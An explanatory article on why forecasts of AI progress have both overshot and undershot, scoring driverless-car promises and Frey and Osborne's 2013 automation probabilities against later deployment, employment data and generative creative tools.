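# Why AI forecasts have erred in both directions: driverless cars and generated creative work

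## How a forecast of AI progress is stated and scored

A forecast of AI progress is a claim about what machines will do and by when. People have made such forecasts since the field began in the 1950s, and two groups are known for erring in opposite directions. Newspapers and carmakers promised self-driving cars for about 2020, but driverless taxis came later and in few cities. Programs that write, draw and compose reached the public in the early 2020s, while experts still listed creativity among the human abilities safest from automation.

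### Overshoot and undershoot

A forecaster overshoots by expecting more progress by a date than occurs, and the event happens later than predicted or has not happened. A forecaster undershoots by expecting less progress than occurs, and the event happens earlier than predicted. For dates, the error is the year of the event minus the forecast year, so an overshoot is positive and an undershoot is negative. The sign is easy to get backwards because a forecaster who overshoots names too early a year. For quantities, such as a number of cars, the error is the forecast minus the outcome, so that a positive error still means an overshoot.

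In 2016, *Business Insider* overshot when it assured readers that 10 million self-driving cars would be on the road by 2020. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell listed this forecast with other promises for 2020 in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), and found that none had come true by mid-2021. Until a predicted event happens, the forecast's final error is unknown, but its minimum error grows each year.

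Forecasts about driving have also undershot. On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a table of dated predictions. One entry, which he reprinted in mid-2026, predicted that a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points in a major US city, even over a restricted area, would arrive no earlier than 2032. According to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), anyone in San Antonio could hail a ride from 14 October 2026 with Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs robotaxis (cars for hire with no human driver inside). On a plain reading, the error is minus six years or more. Brooks has grounds to contest that score, which depends on what counts as driverless.

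### Capability, reliability and deployment

Many disputes about old forecasts come from confusing three kinds of progress. Capability is what a system can do at least sometimes, under favourable conditions. Reliability is how often it does the task without a failure that matters. Deployment is use by paying customers or the public, measurable in rides, users, places or market share.

Suppose someone predicts in 2020 that "robots will clean hotel rooms by 2025". In 2024 a laboratory films a robot making the bed and wiping down the bathroom, on its ninth attempt. In 2025 a hotel tries the robot, which finishes 80 rooms out of 100 without breaking anything or needing help. The hotel wanted 99, since even that rate would mean three botched rooms a day in a building with 300 rooms. It sends the robot back, and no other hotel buys one. The forecaster was right about capability with a year to spare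 but wrong about deployment, and the wording of the prediction allows either reading.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across large parts of San Francisco. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reproduces Waymo's explanation of what happened to its driverless cars. The company had designed them to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they also sometimes asked for confirmation from remote assistance, meaning a person elsewhere who guides a car when it asks for help. So many requests arrived at once that the answers came late, and stationary cars blocked intersections. The cars were capable of crossing at dark signals, but the service was unreliable in an unusual situation, partly because of staffing.

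Brooks argues that research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and change in the wider economy all move at different speeds, and that people err by assuming they move at the same speed. A demonstration can mislead people even about capability. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, points out that having one system that handles language well and another that handles vision well doesn't mean anyone can combine them to do a job that needs both. He also prefers to speak of several "states of the art", since the best result may depend on the world's largest computer cluster or on weeks of tuning by specialists, and is different without them.

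### Levels of driving automation, and generative models

Engineers have a standard vocabulary for driving automation. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the international engineering association SAE, defines six levels, and *Levels of Automation*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, explains them in plain words. At Level 0 a person drives, with at most momentary warnings or emergency interventions from the car. At Level 1 the car gives continuous help with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both, but at either level the driver stays fully responsible. At Level 3 the system drives while a person stays available to take over on request. At Level 4 the system needs no human to take over, but it drives only within a limited area and set of conditions. At Level 5 it drives without those limits.

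A level on the scale applies to the feature engaged at the time, so one car can operate at different levels on the same trip. A level also describes the roles that the designers intended, whatever the actual performance, so it cannot be used to score reliability. FAME's *Level 4*, an entry in a European glossary, describes driving with no expectation that a user will need to intervene. A car that gets stuck every afternoon can therefore still be Level 4.

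Most of the famous forecasts use the word "self-driving", which is not one of the defined levels of driving automation. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), published by ISO, the international standards body, lists "self-driving" and "autonomous" as deprecated terms. Because the word is ambiguous, a forecast of self-driving cars has come true for passengers in some cities but not for people who want to buy one. NHTSA states that no Level 4 or Level 5 vehicle is available for consumers to buy, and that every vehicle on sale in the United States needs the driver's full attention.

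Generated creative work is made with a generative model, a program that developers train on many examples so that it can produce new text, images, sound or video. The user typically describes in words what they want, and the program returns a finished piece within seconds or minutes.

### What a scorable forecast contains

A forecast can be scored only if it states an event, a date or a probability (preferably a probability that the event happens by a date), and a resolution criterion, which is the test that decides whether the event has happened. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) likewise calls for targets that are well specified and can be evaluated unambiguously. Its example of a successful forecast comes from a 1995 textbook, in which Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly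 predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. "Human-level" machine intelligence, the most common target of AI forecasts, has no accepted numerical rating like the one used in chess.

A loosely worded forecast can still be clearly wrong. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, which was false in 1980 on any reading. Loose wording becomes a problem when a forecast partly comes true, because a reasonable person could then score it as right or wrong.

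In February, for example, Waymo (2026) announced that it would invite riders in San Antonio on a rolling basis and open the service to everyone later in the year, which it did on 14 October. A forecast of "a robotaxi service in San Antonio by June 2026" would be right if invited riders count and wrong if anyone must be able to book. The same question arises for San Diego and Tampa, though the gap is shorter. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reported on 2 September that Waymo was opening rides gradually after tens of thousands had signed up, and the company announced access for anyone six weeks later.

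A forecast's score also depends on the unit counted. Late in October, Waymo set out to add nearly 250 square miles of service within a week, all in places where it already operated (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). A forecaster who counts cities would record no progress that week. The same forecaster would count San Diego as a full city from the day it opened, with a service area of about 50 square miles (UA.News, *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles*).

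Scoring the contested entry from 2018 depends on the same kind of choice. Brooks argues in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that everyone in 2018 took "driverless" to mean cars that drove themselves, whereas Waymo has remote staff who can give a car commands and gig workers who shut doors that passengers left open. He uses the label "hemming and hawing" for events that look like the one he predicted but rely on undisclosed human help. For a different entry, on taxi services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities, he relaxes the test and counts Waymo's kind of service. If the relaxed test also applies to the contested entry, which is dated 2032, his date was at least six years too late, while under the strict test the entry is still open. The wording he published in 2018 does not mention remote staff, which favours the relaxed test, though his account of what people then meant by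 "driverless" is fair.

### Scoring dates

Brooks's table uses two kinds of date. "No earlier than 2028" is wrong only if the event happens before 2028, which would mean the forecast underestimated progress, while "by 2028" is wrong only if 2028 ends without the event, which would mean it overestimated progress. A forecaster who gives only distant "no earlier than" dates will look very accurate for decades, so a fair score has to account for how unlikely those forecasts were to be wrong.

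A forecast can also be marked correct despite an error in the forecaster's thinking. Brooks predicted that a major city would ban parking and human drivers from a sizeable area, so that driverless cars could operate freely there, no earlier than 2027 and by 2031. By mid-2026 hardly any city had considered it. He marked the first date as accurate but said that he had been too optimistic, and he judged the second date to be at serious risk of being wrong. A pair of dates like this is more informative than a single date because the forecast can be wrong if the event happens too early or too late.

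A person's median date for an event is the year by which they think it is as likely as not to have happened. A group's median forecast is the date that half of its members' forecasts fall before and half fall after. Surveys often combine the two. For example, Mitchell cites polls of AI researchers from 2016 and 2018 in which the median respondent gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by some date between 2040 and 2060.

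A single median date tells us little about a forecaster's judgement, however large the error, because someone who gives a 50 percent chance of arrival by 2030 also gives a 50 percent chance of a later date. A better test uses many milestones, which are described tasks that a machine has yet to achieve when the forecast is made. If the medians are good, about half of the milestones should be reached by their median dates. Suppose only one in ten is. If the ten were independent, good medians would produce a result that bad or worse 11 times in 1,024, or about 1 percent of the time, and the natural conclusion would be that the forecaster expected progress too soon. AI milestones are not independent, since one advance can bring several at once, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests.

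In 2026, a milestone with a median date of 2035 can enter the results only by arriving early, because nobody can yet call it late. A tally of everything resolved so far will therefore lean towards forecasts that undershot progress. Counting only milestones whose median dates have passed, and measuring what share had arrived by those dates, avoids this bias.

### Scoring probabilities

For probabilities the usual measure is the Brier score. As University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains it, one codes each event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, subtracts that from the stated probability, squares the difference, and takes the mean:

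Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who answers 0.5 to every question gets 0.25. The example below uses two imaginary forecasters and splits the hotel robot prediction into separate claims.

| Claim | Outcome | Enthusiast | Squared error | Doubter | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robot cleans one room by 2025 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
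| It succeeds in 99 rooms of 100 by 2025 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Hotels pay for it by 2025 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Mean | | | 0.38 | | 0.07 |

The enthusiast did better on capability but still scored worse overall than a constant forecast of 50%. The Brier score measures the size of the errors but not their direction, because squaring removes the sign. Averaging the unsquared differences, probability minus outcome, shows the direction. The average is +0.47 for the enthusiast, a clear overshoot, and −0.03 for the doubter.

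Glenn Brier devised the score for the US Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) because he wanted a system that forecasters could not game. He wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself". For example, someone who believes an event is 70 percent likely and says so has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Claiming to be certain of the event would raise the expected score to 0.30, which is worse.

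Brier's own version of the score adds up the errors for both rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is double the modern figure for yes-or-no events. His ten sample forecasts scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecast of 30 percent every time would have scored 0.42. The sample forecasts cut that error by about 55 percent, which is more informative than the raw 0.19 because some sets of questions are easier than others. For the same reason, NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, warns in its training slides against comparing Brier scores across different samples.

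### Famous misses and the error rate

This arithmetic doesn't help if forecasts were chosen for the sample because they failed. People remember and repeat bold predictions more than cautious ones like "probably some time after 2030". In a hypothetical set of 1,000 forecasts, 100 are bold and 90 of those are wrong, while 900 are cautious and 180 of those are wrong. The true error rate is 27 percent, but a collector who finds only the bold forecasts will report 90 percent. Mitchell chose the failed promises for 2020 to illustrate overconfidence, which they do, but they cannot show how common it was. Gruetzemacher and colleagues put the details of the successful chess forecast in a footnote.

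Surveys with a fixed list of questions partly solve this problem, as do tables like Brooks's, where the forecaster publishes every entry in advance and reviews them all each year. But someone still has to choose the entries. Brooks wrote some of his in response to pronouncements by the head of SpaceX, which tilts the list towards subjects where expectations were already high. He also recalls that in 2018 he almost added a date for Bitcoin's fall to $200 but decided against it.

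## Economists' lists of tasks beyond computers, 2004 and 2013

Economists who study work often ask what computers cannot do, because the answer suggests which jobs will last and which skills are worth learning. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), Frank Levy and Richard Murnane listed driving in traffic among the tasks people would keep doing. In 2013, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne wrote that driving could be automated and named creative work as one of the areas safe from automation. Both pairs explained their reasoning, so readers can see where it went wrong.

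### The left turn

A conventional computer program is a list of instructions that somebody has to be able to write down. Levy and Murnane treated this requirement as the limit on what computers could take over. A clerk who works out wages follows rules that fit in a manual. A driver turning left across oncoming traffic has to judge how fast the nearest car is coming, whether it is slowing down and whether a pedestrian is about to step out, but could not explain exactly how. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) quotes Levy and Murnane as finding it "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules that can replicate a driver's behaviour".

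The argument grew out of work from 2003, in which Levy and Murnane, with the economist David Autor, sorted workplace tasks by whether they were manual or cognitive and by whether they were routine, meaning that they follow explicit rules a machine can carry out. They gave driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque as everyday examples of non-routine tasks. Frey and Osborne credit this scheme with correctly predicting, for its time, that computers would replace people mainly in routine work and make people in non-routine cognitive work more productive. But "not routine" only described tasks that programmers did not know how to specify in 2003. Using it as a forecast meant assuming that they would not learn to specify many more, and the definition does not support that assumption.

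### The races and Google's announcement

At first, Levy and Murnane seemed to be right. In March 2004 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, offered a million dollars for the fastest driverless vehicle over a 142-mile course in the Mojave Desert. Nobody won, and the best entry, from Carnegie Mellon University, covered a little over seven miles before it left the track on a bend and got stuck. When DARPA repeated the race in October 2005, over 132 miles, five vehicles finished, and Stanford University's vehicle won in just under seven hours.

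There was no oncoming traffic in the desert, so the left turn remained untested until DARPA's urban race in November 2007. Eleven vehicles started a course of about 60 miles through the streets of a closed air base in California. They had to obey traffic law and share the road with each other and with human-driven cars. Six finished, and Carnegie Mellon's took first place. In October 2010 Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves on public roads, with a trained person behind the wheel.

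The 2004 passage gives no date, so its error can't be measured in years. It was too pessimistic about capability, since six vehicles coped with moving traffic three years later. It was a much better guide to deployment. Someone who became a taxi driver in 2004 because of the book would have worked for many years before facing a driverless competitor. Frey and Osborne overstate the passage when they report it as an assertion that driving cannot be automated, because "hard to imagine" is a weaker claim.

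The argument fails in two places. A machine can turn left without replicating a driver's behaviour, by measuring the distance and speed of each approaching car, looking in every direction at once, and waiting for a long enough gap. Engineers also do not have to state every rule, because a program can learn regularities from many examples.

### Data in place of rules

Frey and Osborne based their forecast on the argument that engineers with enough data can measure how well a program does a task, and keep improving it, even if nobody can say how people do it. Google, for example, could check its translation software against United Nations documents, which experts translate into six languages. For driving, the data were detailed three-dimensional maps that Google's cars had collected. A car could carry a map of the whole road network and compare a snowy street with records from the last time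 it snowed. Frey and Osborne concluded that truck driving "will soon be automated" and that forklifts and farm vehicles were "imminently automatable".

More generally, they thought it was already technically possible, given enough data, to automate almost any task that did not run into one of three "engineering bottlenecks". These were perception and manipulation (recognising and handling irregular objects in cluttered places), creative intelligence, and social intelligence (persuading, negotiating and caring for people). They expected work that depended heavily on any of the three to stay with people for the next decade or two.

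Their argument about creativity starts from the philosopher Margaret Boden's definition of a creative idea as one that is both novel and valuable. They accepted that programs could produce novel work, since one called AARON had already made thousands of line drawings and David Cope's EMI software composed music in the style of particular composers. They thought the difficulty was getting a program to recognize value. To tell a good poem from a merely new one, it would need our creative values to be stated clearly enough to encode, and they noted that those values differ between cultures and change over time.

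Frey and Osborne's argument about creative work repeats the mistake about the left turn. They recognized that a machine could learn to drive from examples without anyone writing down the rules, but they still thought somebody had to write down what makes a poem good. A program can also learn from millions of existing poems, stories and pictures, and from people's ratings of its attempts, even if those people don't explain their ratings. Frey and Osborne wrote that to make a subtle joke, a computer would need a store of knowledge as rich as a person's and some method of benchmarking the joke's subtlety. In 2013 they presented this as an obstacle, but it is roughly what developers later did.

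Frey and Osborne also identified two problems that make driving hard, but they raised them in their discussion of robot hands. They note that existing solutions are unreliable over the many small variations of a task that a robot repeats thousands of times a day, and that robots are bad at recovering from their own mistakes. A taxi in a city faces both problems, but Frey and Osborne treated driving mostly as a matter of navigation and sensing, which maps and lasers had made much easier.

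### From 70 labels to 702 probabilities

Frey and Osborne took the study's numbers from O\*NET, a US Labor Department database that rates occupations by the tasks and abilities they involve. After merging some entries and dropping others, they had 702 occupations, which covered 97 percent of American employment.

With a group of machine learning researchers, they first labelled by hand the 70 of these jobs they felt surest about. They read each job's description and asked whether state-of-the-art equipment, with plenty of data available, could do all of its tasks, marking 1 for yes and 0 for no. The appendix shows 37 ones and 33 zeros. Taxi drivers, bus drivers, delivery drivers and technical writers got a 1. Fashion designers, lawyers and the clergy got a 0.

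They then described all 702 occupations by nine O\*NET ratings that match the bottlenecks:

- for perception and manipulation, finger dexterity, manual dexterity and how often the job means working in a cramped space
- for creative intelligence, originality and knowledge of the fine arts
- for social intelligence, social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others.

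Most of the ratings are levels of difficulty. For manual dexterity, O\*NET's example of a low level is screwing in a light bulb, and its example of a high level is open-heart surgery.

A classifier, meaning a program that learns to sort cases from labelled examples, then worked out how the nine ratings went with the labels. It assigns each job a hidden score, f, and converts the score into a probability:

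probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of about 2.1 gives 0.89. They chose a Gaussian process classifier, which gives similar scores to jobs with similar ratings. The effect of a rating can vary between groups of jobs, so originality can matter a great deal in one group and hardly at all in another. For a job unlike any of the 70 examples, the probability moves closer to 0.5.

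To check the classifier, they trained it on half of the labelled jobs, tested it on the other half, and repeated this for 100 random splits. They measured roughly how often it ranked a job labelled 1 above a job labelled 0, so a score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The classifier averaged 0.89, against 0.83 for a simpler model in which each rating has a fixed effect. This is a good result, but it only shows that the experts' labels follow a pattern in the nine ratings. If the experts had all made the same mistake about driving, the classifier would have learned it and scored just as well.

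In the last step the classifier gave a probability to every occupation, including the 70 it had been trained on, and some of the results contradict the labels. Restaurant servers had a label of 0 but a probability of 0.94, and surveyors had a label of 1 but a probability of 0.38. The think tank American Action Forum criticised the study for these contradictions in *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence*. Frey and Osborne had intended some disagreement, since they regarded their own labels as fallible and wanted the classifier to correct them. But nothing in the procedure shows whether the label or the probability is wrong. Delivery drivers, with a label of 1, and hotel and household maids, with a label of 0, both received a probability of 0.69. None of the nine ratings covers traffic, so the classifier had no data showing that one of these jobs consists mostly of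 driving.

### The 47 percent

Frey and Osborne classed occupations as high risk if their probability of computerisation was above 0.7, and as low risk if it was below 0.3. High-risk occupations employed 47 percent of American workers, medium-risk occupations 19 percent, and low-risk occupations 33 percent. The 47 percent is not an estimate of how many jobs will disappear, and it depends on where the upper threshold is set. Delivery drivers, for example, fall just below it.

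Frey and Osborne wrote that high-risk jobs were potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", which from 2013 means some time around 2023 to 2033. They add that the probabilities can be read as a rough timeline, with the highest going first. That reading does not separate likelihood from timing, so a score of 0.98 could mean that machines will almost certainly take over a job eventually or that they will take it over soon.

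In "The Future of Employment" (2013), Frey and Osborne expected a first wave of automation to reach most workers in transport and logistics, along with office support and factory work. Automation would then slow while engineers made gradual progress on perception and manipulation, and jobs that depend on creative and social intelligence would come last. This order implies a testable prediction that driving would be automated well before writing.

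### Drivers, writers, artists and models

The appendix lists a probability for each occupation and marks the 70 that the experts labelled. These are the entries closest to driving and creative work:

| Occupation | Probability | Expert label |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 0.89 | 1 |
| Heavy truck drivers | 0.79 | none |
| Light truck and delivery drivers | 0.69 | 1 |
| Ambulance drivers and attendants | 0.25 | none |
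| Models | 0.98 | none |
| Technical writers | 0.89 | 1 |
| Graphic designers | 0.082 | none |
| Fine artists | 0.042 | none |
| Writers and authors | 0.038 | none |
| Fashion designers | 0.021 | 0 |
| Music directors and composers | 0.015 | none |

The forecast for taxi drivers was too early at the short end of its range, and the long end has not yet arrived. Robotaxis carried paying passengers in several American cities by 2026, but people still drove most of the country's taxis. "Soon" was too early for heavy trucks, nearly all of which still had a driver thirteen years later.

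The study estimates the probability that machines will take over every task of an occupation. Its figure for writers, 0.038, looks good as a forecast about the occupation, since machines have not taken over all of a writer's tasks. The reasoning behind the figure has not held up well. Within ten years the public could order a poem or a painting from a generative model, and a substantial part of what Frey and Osborne meant by creative intelligence was no longer a barrier to automation.

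The score of 0.98 for models is the oddest entry, and was probably a lucky hit. A decade later, Frey and Osborne cited it as an early glimpse of what generative AI would do, because companies had begun to produce digital models in large numbers. But no expert had labelled models automatable, and nothing in the 2013 argument concerns synthetic pictures of people. The score came from the nine O\*NET ratings, on which models must have resembled jobs that the experts had labelled automatable. The study also gave photographers, whose work the same technology threatens, a score of 0.021.

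### What the probabilities can predict

The 2013 probabilities refer to a definite event, the full automation of an occupation, but the date is vague. Frey and Osborne say that one can judge whether an occupation is truly computerisable only once machines have taken it over, at some indeterminate point in the future. Only the low probabilities could therefore turn out wrong, because an occupation with a high one might still be automated later.

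The forecasts can be scored only if they are given a date, and the score depends on the date chosen. If 0.89 for taxi drivers meant the probability of full automation by 2023, the squared error would be 0.89², or 0.79, which is very poor. The error for writers would be 0.001. If the date is 2033, neither forecast can be scored yet.

Frey and Osborne also said that they were not forecasting how many jobs firms would automate. They left out wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public acceptance, and they ignored cases where a machine does part of a job and the worker spends the time saved on other tasks. So a high probability is not a forecast that employment will fall, and such a fall would not confirm it. The probabilities are based on the judgement of a group of researchers in 2013 about which jobs were technically possible to automate, which a classifier extended to similar jobs.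 That judgement was too optimistic about how reliably computers could drive and too pessimistic about their ability to do creative work.

### The authors' reappraisal in 2023

Ten years later, in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, Frey and Osborne asked whether they had underestimated automation. They conceded that many social tasks done through a screen, which they had thought beyond machines, now looked automatable, as did creative tasks that consist of recombining existing ideas. They returned to their earlier remark about jokes and observed that developers now had both the database and the means of benchmarking. They also expected machines to replace telemarketers, forklift drivers and copy editors.

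They did not change their view on other points. They argued that in-person contact remains valuable and that language models have no bodies. They also distinguished recombination from invention in creative work. A system can mix Mozart with Schubert, but no mixture of the two yields Arvo Pärt, and no collection of impressionist paintings contains the idea behind Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain*, a urinal that he presented as art. Training needs a target, and it is hard to specify one for something entirely new. They cited a crowdsourcing experiment in which an AI system's solutions had potentially high financial value but were generally less novel than people's.

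The distinction between derivative and original work is sensible, but it narrows the 2013 claim, which treated poems, musical compositions, recipes and jokes in general as hard to automate. Most working writers and illustrators produce variations on familiar forms and seldom make anything as original as *Fountain*. If machines can handle the variations, far fewer people are protected from automation than the 2013 argument suggested.

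Frey and Osborne explained the difficulty of automating driving partly by the stakes. An invented reference in an essay does little harm and can be deleted, but a fatal crash cannot be reversed. Traffic also produces too many rare events for the training data to cover. Both points are reasonable. They were less convincing when they wrote, in the same discussion, that jobs built on complex perception and manipulation remain fairly safe, "as we deemed that they were in 2013". In 2013 they had rated taxi drivers at 0.89 and said that truck driving would soon be automated. In effect, they moved driving to the safe side of the list without saying that they had earlier put it on the other side.

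In 2023, Frey and Osborne also predicted that automation of perception tasks would remain limited to structured places such as warehouses over the coming years. They wrote that driverless vehicles had so far been confined to relatively structured settings such as harbours and mines, although they acknowledged robotaxi trials from San Francisco to Shenzhen. Their forecast was too cautious, as by 2026 Waymo was selling rides to the general public on ordinary streets in several cities. They had overestimated progress on driverless cars in 2013 and underestimated it in 2023, both times because they relied on how the technology looked at that moment.

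They were similarly cautious about language models. They suggested that such models might not become much more capable than those of 2023, because developers had already used so much of the available text and training was so expensive. Larger models alone, they thought, would not add much to the scope of automation. This forecast has held up poorly, at least for programming. They had written that GitHub's coding assistant would not replace coders, and by early 2026 Spotify was reporting that its developers mostly reviewed code that AI had written. However, the forecast applied only "in the absence of major breakthroughs", and without a definition of a breakthrough nobody can show it to be wrong.

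### The Chicago Fed's check against employment

Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compared the 2013 probabilities with what happened to employment. They began with the 40 occupations where an AI assistant seemed most applicable and the 40 where it seemed least applicable, according to Microsoft researchers' analysis of 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot assistant. They matched 70 of these 80 occupations to the 2013 list and used official statistics to track their employment and wages from 2019 to 2024. They started in 2019, six years after the forecasts, because the government had changed its classification of occupations.

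| 2013 risk group | Occupations | Average change in employment | Occupations that shrank | Average change in wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.7 and above) | 36 | −3% | 21 | +26% |
| Moderate (0.3 to 0.7) | 18 | −6% | 11 | +21% |
| Low (below 0.3) | 16 | +8% | 8 | +22% |

This gives the 2013 ranking weak support. Low-risk occupations grew on average and the others shrank, but the averages count every occupation equally, whatever its size, so one unusual case can move them a lot. Employment of models rose by 131 percent, and without them the high-risk average falls to about −6 percent, the same as the moderate group. Employment of prosthodontists, dentists who fit replacement teeth, grew by 55 percent, and without them the low-risk average drops from 8 percent to about 5. The share of occupations that shrank differs less between groups than the averages do. It was 58 percent in the high-risk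 group, 61 percent in the moderate group and 50 percent in the low-risk group.

The 2013 study predicted some occupations well and others badly. It did well on telemarketers, switchboard operators and proofreaders. Telemarketers, whose 0.99 probability of automation was among the highest in the study, lost 51 percent of their jobs, the largest fall of all. Switchboard operators lost 47 percent, and proofreaders, at 0.84, lost 33 percent. But the number of technical writers, whom the experts had marked as fully automatable, grew by 9 percent. Writers and authors grew by 4 percent and editors shrank by 1 percent, which fits their low probabilities. The number of models also grew, which weakens the claim that the study foresaw their replacement. Their average wage rose by 124 percent, though an increase that large may partly reflect a change in who was counted.

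If the high-risk probabilities had meant full automation within a decade, about 32 of these 36 occupations should have disappeared by 2024, since their average probability is 0.885, but none had. On that reading, the 2013 study greatly overestimated the automation of office and manual jobs as well as driving. A defender could reply that the study was about what machines could do, regardless of what firms chose to do, and employment figures cannot show whether machines could do these jobs.

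Broady and colleagues make no causal claim. The pandemic falls in the middle of their five-year period, and most of the period came before generative AI was widely used, since ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022. They also argue that technology has since narrowed all three of the 2013 bottlenecks, but their evidence is uneven. For creativity, they cite a 2024 experiment in which people found ChatGPT's jokes at least as funny as jokes written by humans, which bears directly on the 2013 example. For perception and manipulation, they rely largely on demonstrations, such as a four-legged robot playing badminton, which show that a robot can do a task but not how often it fails.

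The sample consists of occupations chosen by how much or how little Copilot could help, so it leaves out taxi drivers, heavy truck drivers and fine artists and cannot test the forecasts about driverless cars or generated pictures. It does include industrial truck and tractor operators, a category that covers forklift drivers. In 2013 the experts gave this job a 1 and the classifier gave it 0.93, and in 2023 Frey and Osborne again predicted that it would disappear. Its drivers work on flat floors in buildings that a company can rearrange to suit a machine, which is about as favourable a setting as driving offers. Employment in the job rose by 28 percent between 2019 and 2024.

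## Company dates for driverless cars, 2012 to 2026

Levy and Murnane gave no date for driverless cars, and Frey and Osborne gave a vague one. From 2012 onwards, executives at technology firms and carmakers named the year in which people would ride in driverless cars, and some also said how many cars there would be. Most of these forecasts were years too early, though a few came close. Tesla missed more of its dates than any other company, but by late 2026 it was adding robotaxis quickly.

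### Promises made between 2012 and 2017

At the signing of California's law on driverless cars in September 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said you could count on one hand the years until ordinary people could experience the cars, which makes 2017 his latest date. In a talk in March 2015, Chris Urmson, who ran Google's car project, implied a date around September 2019. He said his eldest son, then 11, could get a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure that didn't happen.

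In August 2016, Ford's chief executive, Mark Fields, promised a Level 4 car by 2021 with no steering wheel or accelerator, for use within a predefined area. A 2019 Quartz timeline misdates this promise to 2015. Also in 2016, Lyft's president, John Zimmer, wrote that most of the company's rides would be in fully autonomous cars within five years (cited in Gizmodo's 2021 review of such promises). In November 2017, General Motors told investors that it expected to launch driverless cars at scale in dense cities in 2019.

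| Forecaster and year | Promise | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people can experience driverless cars | 2017 | Waymo began charging for rides in Arizona in 2018, with safety drivers |
| Chris Urmson, Google, 2015 | His son will not need a driving licence | About the end of 2019 | Driverless rides in one suburb of Phoenix |
| Wang Jin, Baidu, 2015 | Driverless cars on sale to Chinese consumers | 2020 | Missed |
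| Mark Fields, Ford, 2016 | A Level 4 car with no steering wheel | 2021 | Missed; Ford closed its driverless venture in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides in autonomous cars | 2021 | Missed; in 2019 Lyft moved the target to 2029 |
| General Motors, 2017 | Driverless cars at scale in dense cities | 2019 | Small paid service in San Francisco in 2022, closed since |
| Honda, 2017 | A Level 3 car on the market | 2020 | March 2021 |

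How badly Brin missed depends on what he meant by experiencing a driverless car. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, was charging the public for rides a year after his deadline, though with an employee behind the wheel. Brooks (2023) notes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* that Waymo began running cars with no driver in Chandler, Arizona, during 2019. Urmson had set a harder test, which was still unmet because a teenager who wanted to drive anywhere needed a licence.

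Honda missed its target date by about three months. Its promise was much easier to keep than Ford's, because a Level 3 car can return control to the person in the driver's seat when it can't handle a situation, while Ford had promised a car with no steering wheel.

Others in the industry were cautious too. In 2014 Travis Kalanick, then head of Uber, called driverless cars a "multi-decade transition" and wrote that he would see people in 2035. Gill Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, said in 2017 that no carmaker or technology company was close to Level 5. That year the consulting firm McKinsey wrote that Level 4 vehicles would probably appear within five years, limited to particular areas and uses. It added that validating them might take years, because they first had to encounter so many uncommon situations. Five years later, Cruise was selling night-time rides in parts of San Francisco.

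McKinsey's forecast shows that an outsider could see the main obstacle by 2017. Pratt's and Kalanick's statements are weaker evidence that the optimists should have known better. Pratt was talking about Level 5, and Ford had promised only Level 4 in a limited area, so both could have been right. Kalanick was reassuring Uber's drivers, who had good reason to want a distant date.

By 2019 carmakers had begun to back away from their dates for driverless cars. Ford's chief executive, Jim Hackett, admitted that the company had "overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles" and said that the first version of its driverless car would be heavily constrained. Volvo pushed back its 2021 date. According to Quartz, few companies would still name a year.

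### Brooks's chart of 20 predictions

In his annual reviews, Brooks has reprinted a chart of industry executives' public predictions, as of March 2017, about when driverless cars would arrive (Brooks, 2023, *My Early Experience with Self Driving Cars*). The chart gives the year of each prediction and the year promised. Brooks shades the promised year pink if it has passed without the prediction coming true, and adds an orange arrow if he has noticed the company retracting the promise.

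The chart holds 20 predictions, 18 of which were due by the end of 2025. Those 18 form two groups, one with dates from around 2018 to 2021 and the other with dates in 2024 and 2025. In January 2026 Brooks scored all 18 as missed and wrote that none had come true late either.

The 18 failures are strong evidence that this set of promises was unreliable. If each promise had an independent 15 percent chance of success, at least one would have succeeded about 95 percent of the time. But the promises were not independent, because the companies were working on the same problem with similar methods, and one shared mistake about its difficulty could have made them all fail.

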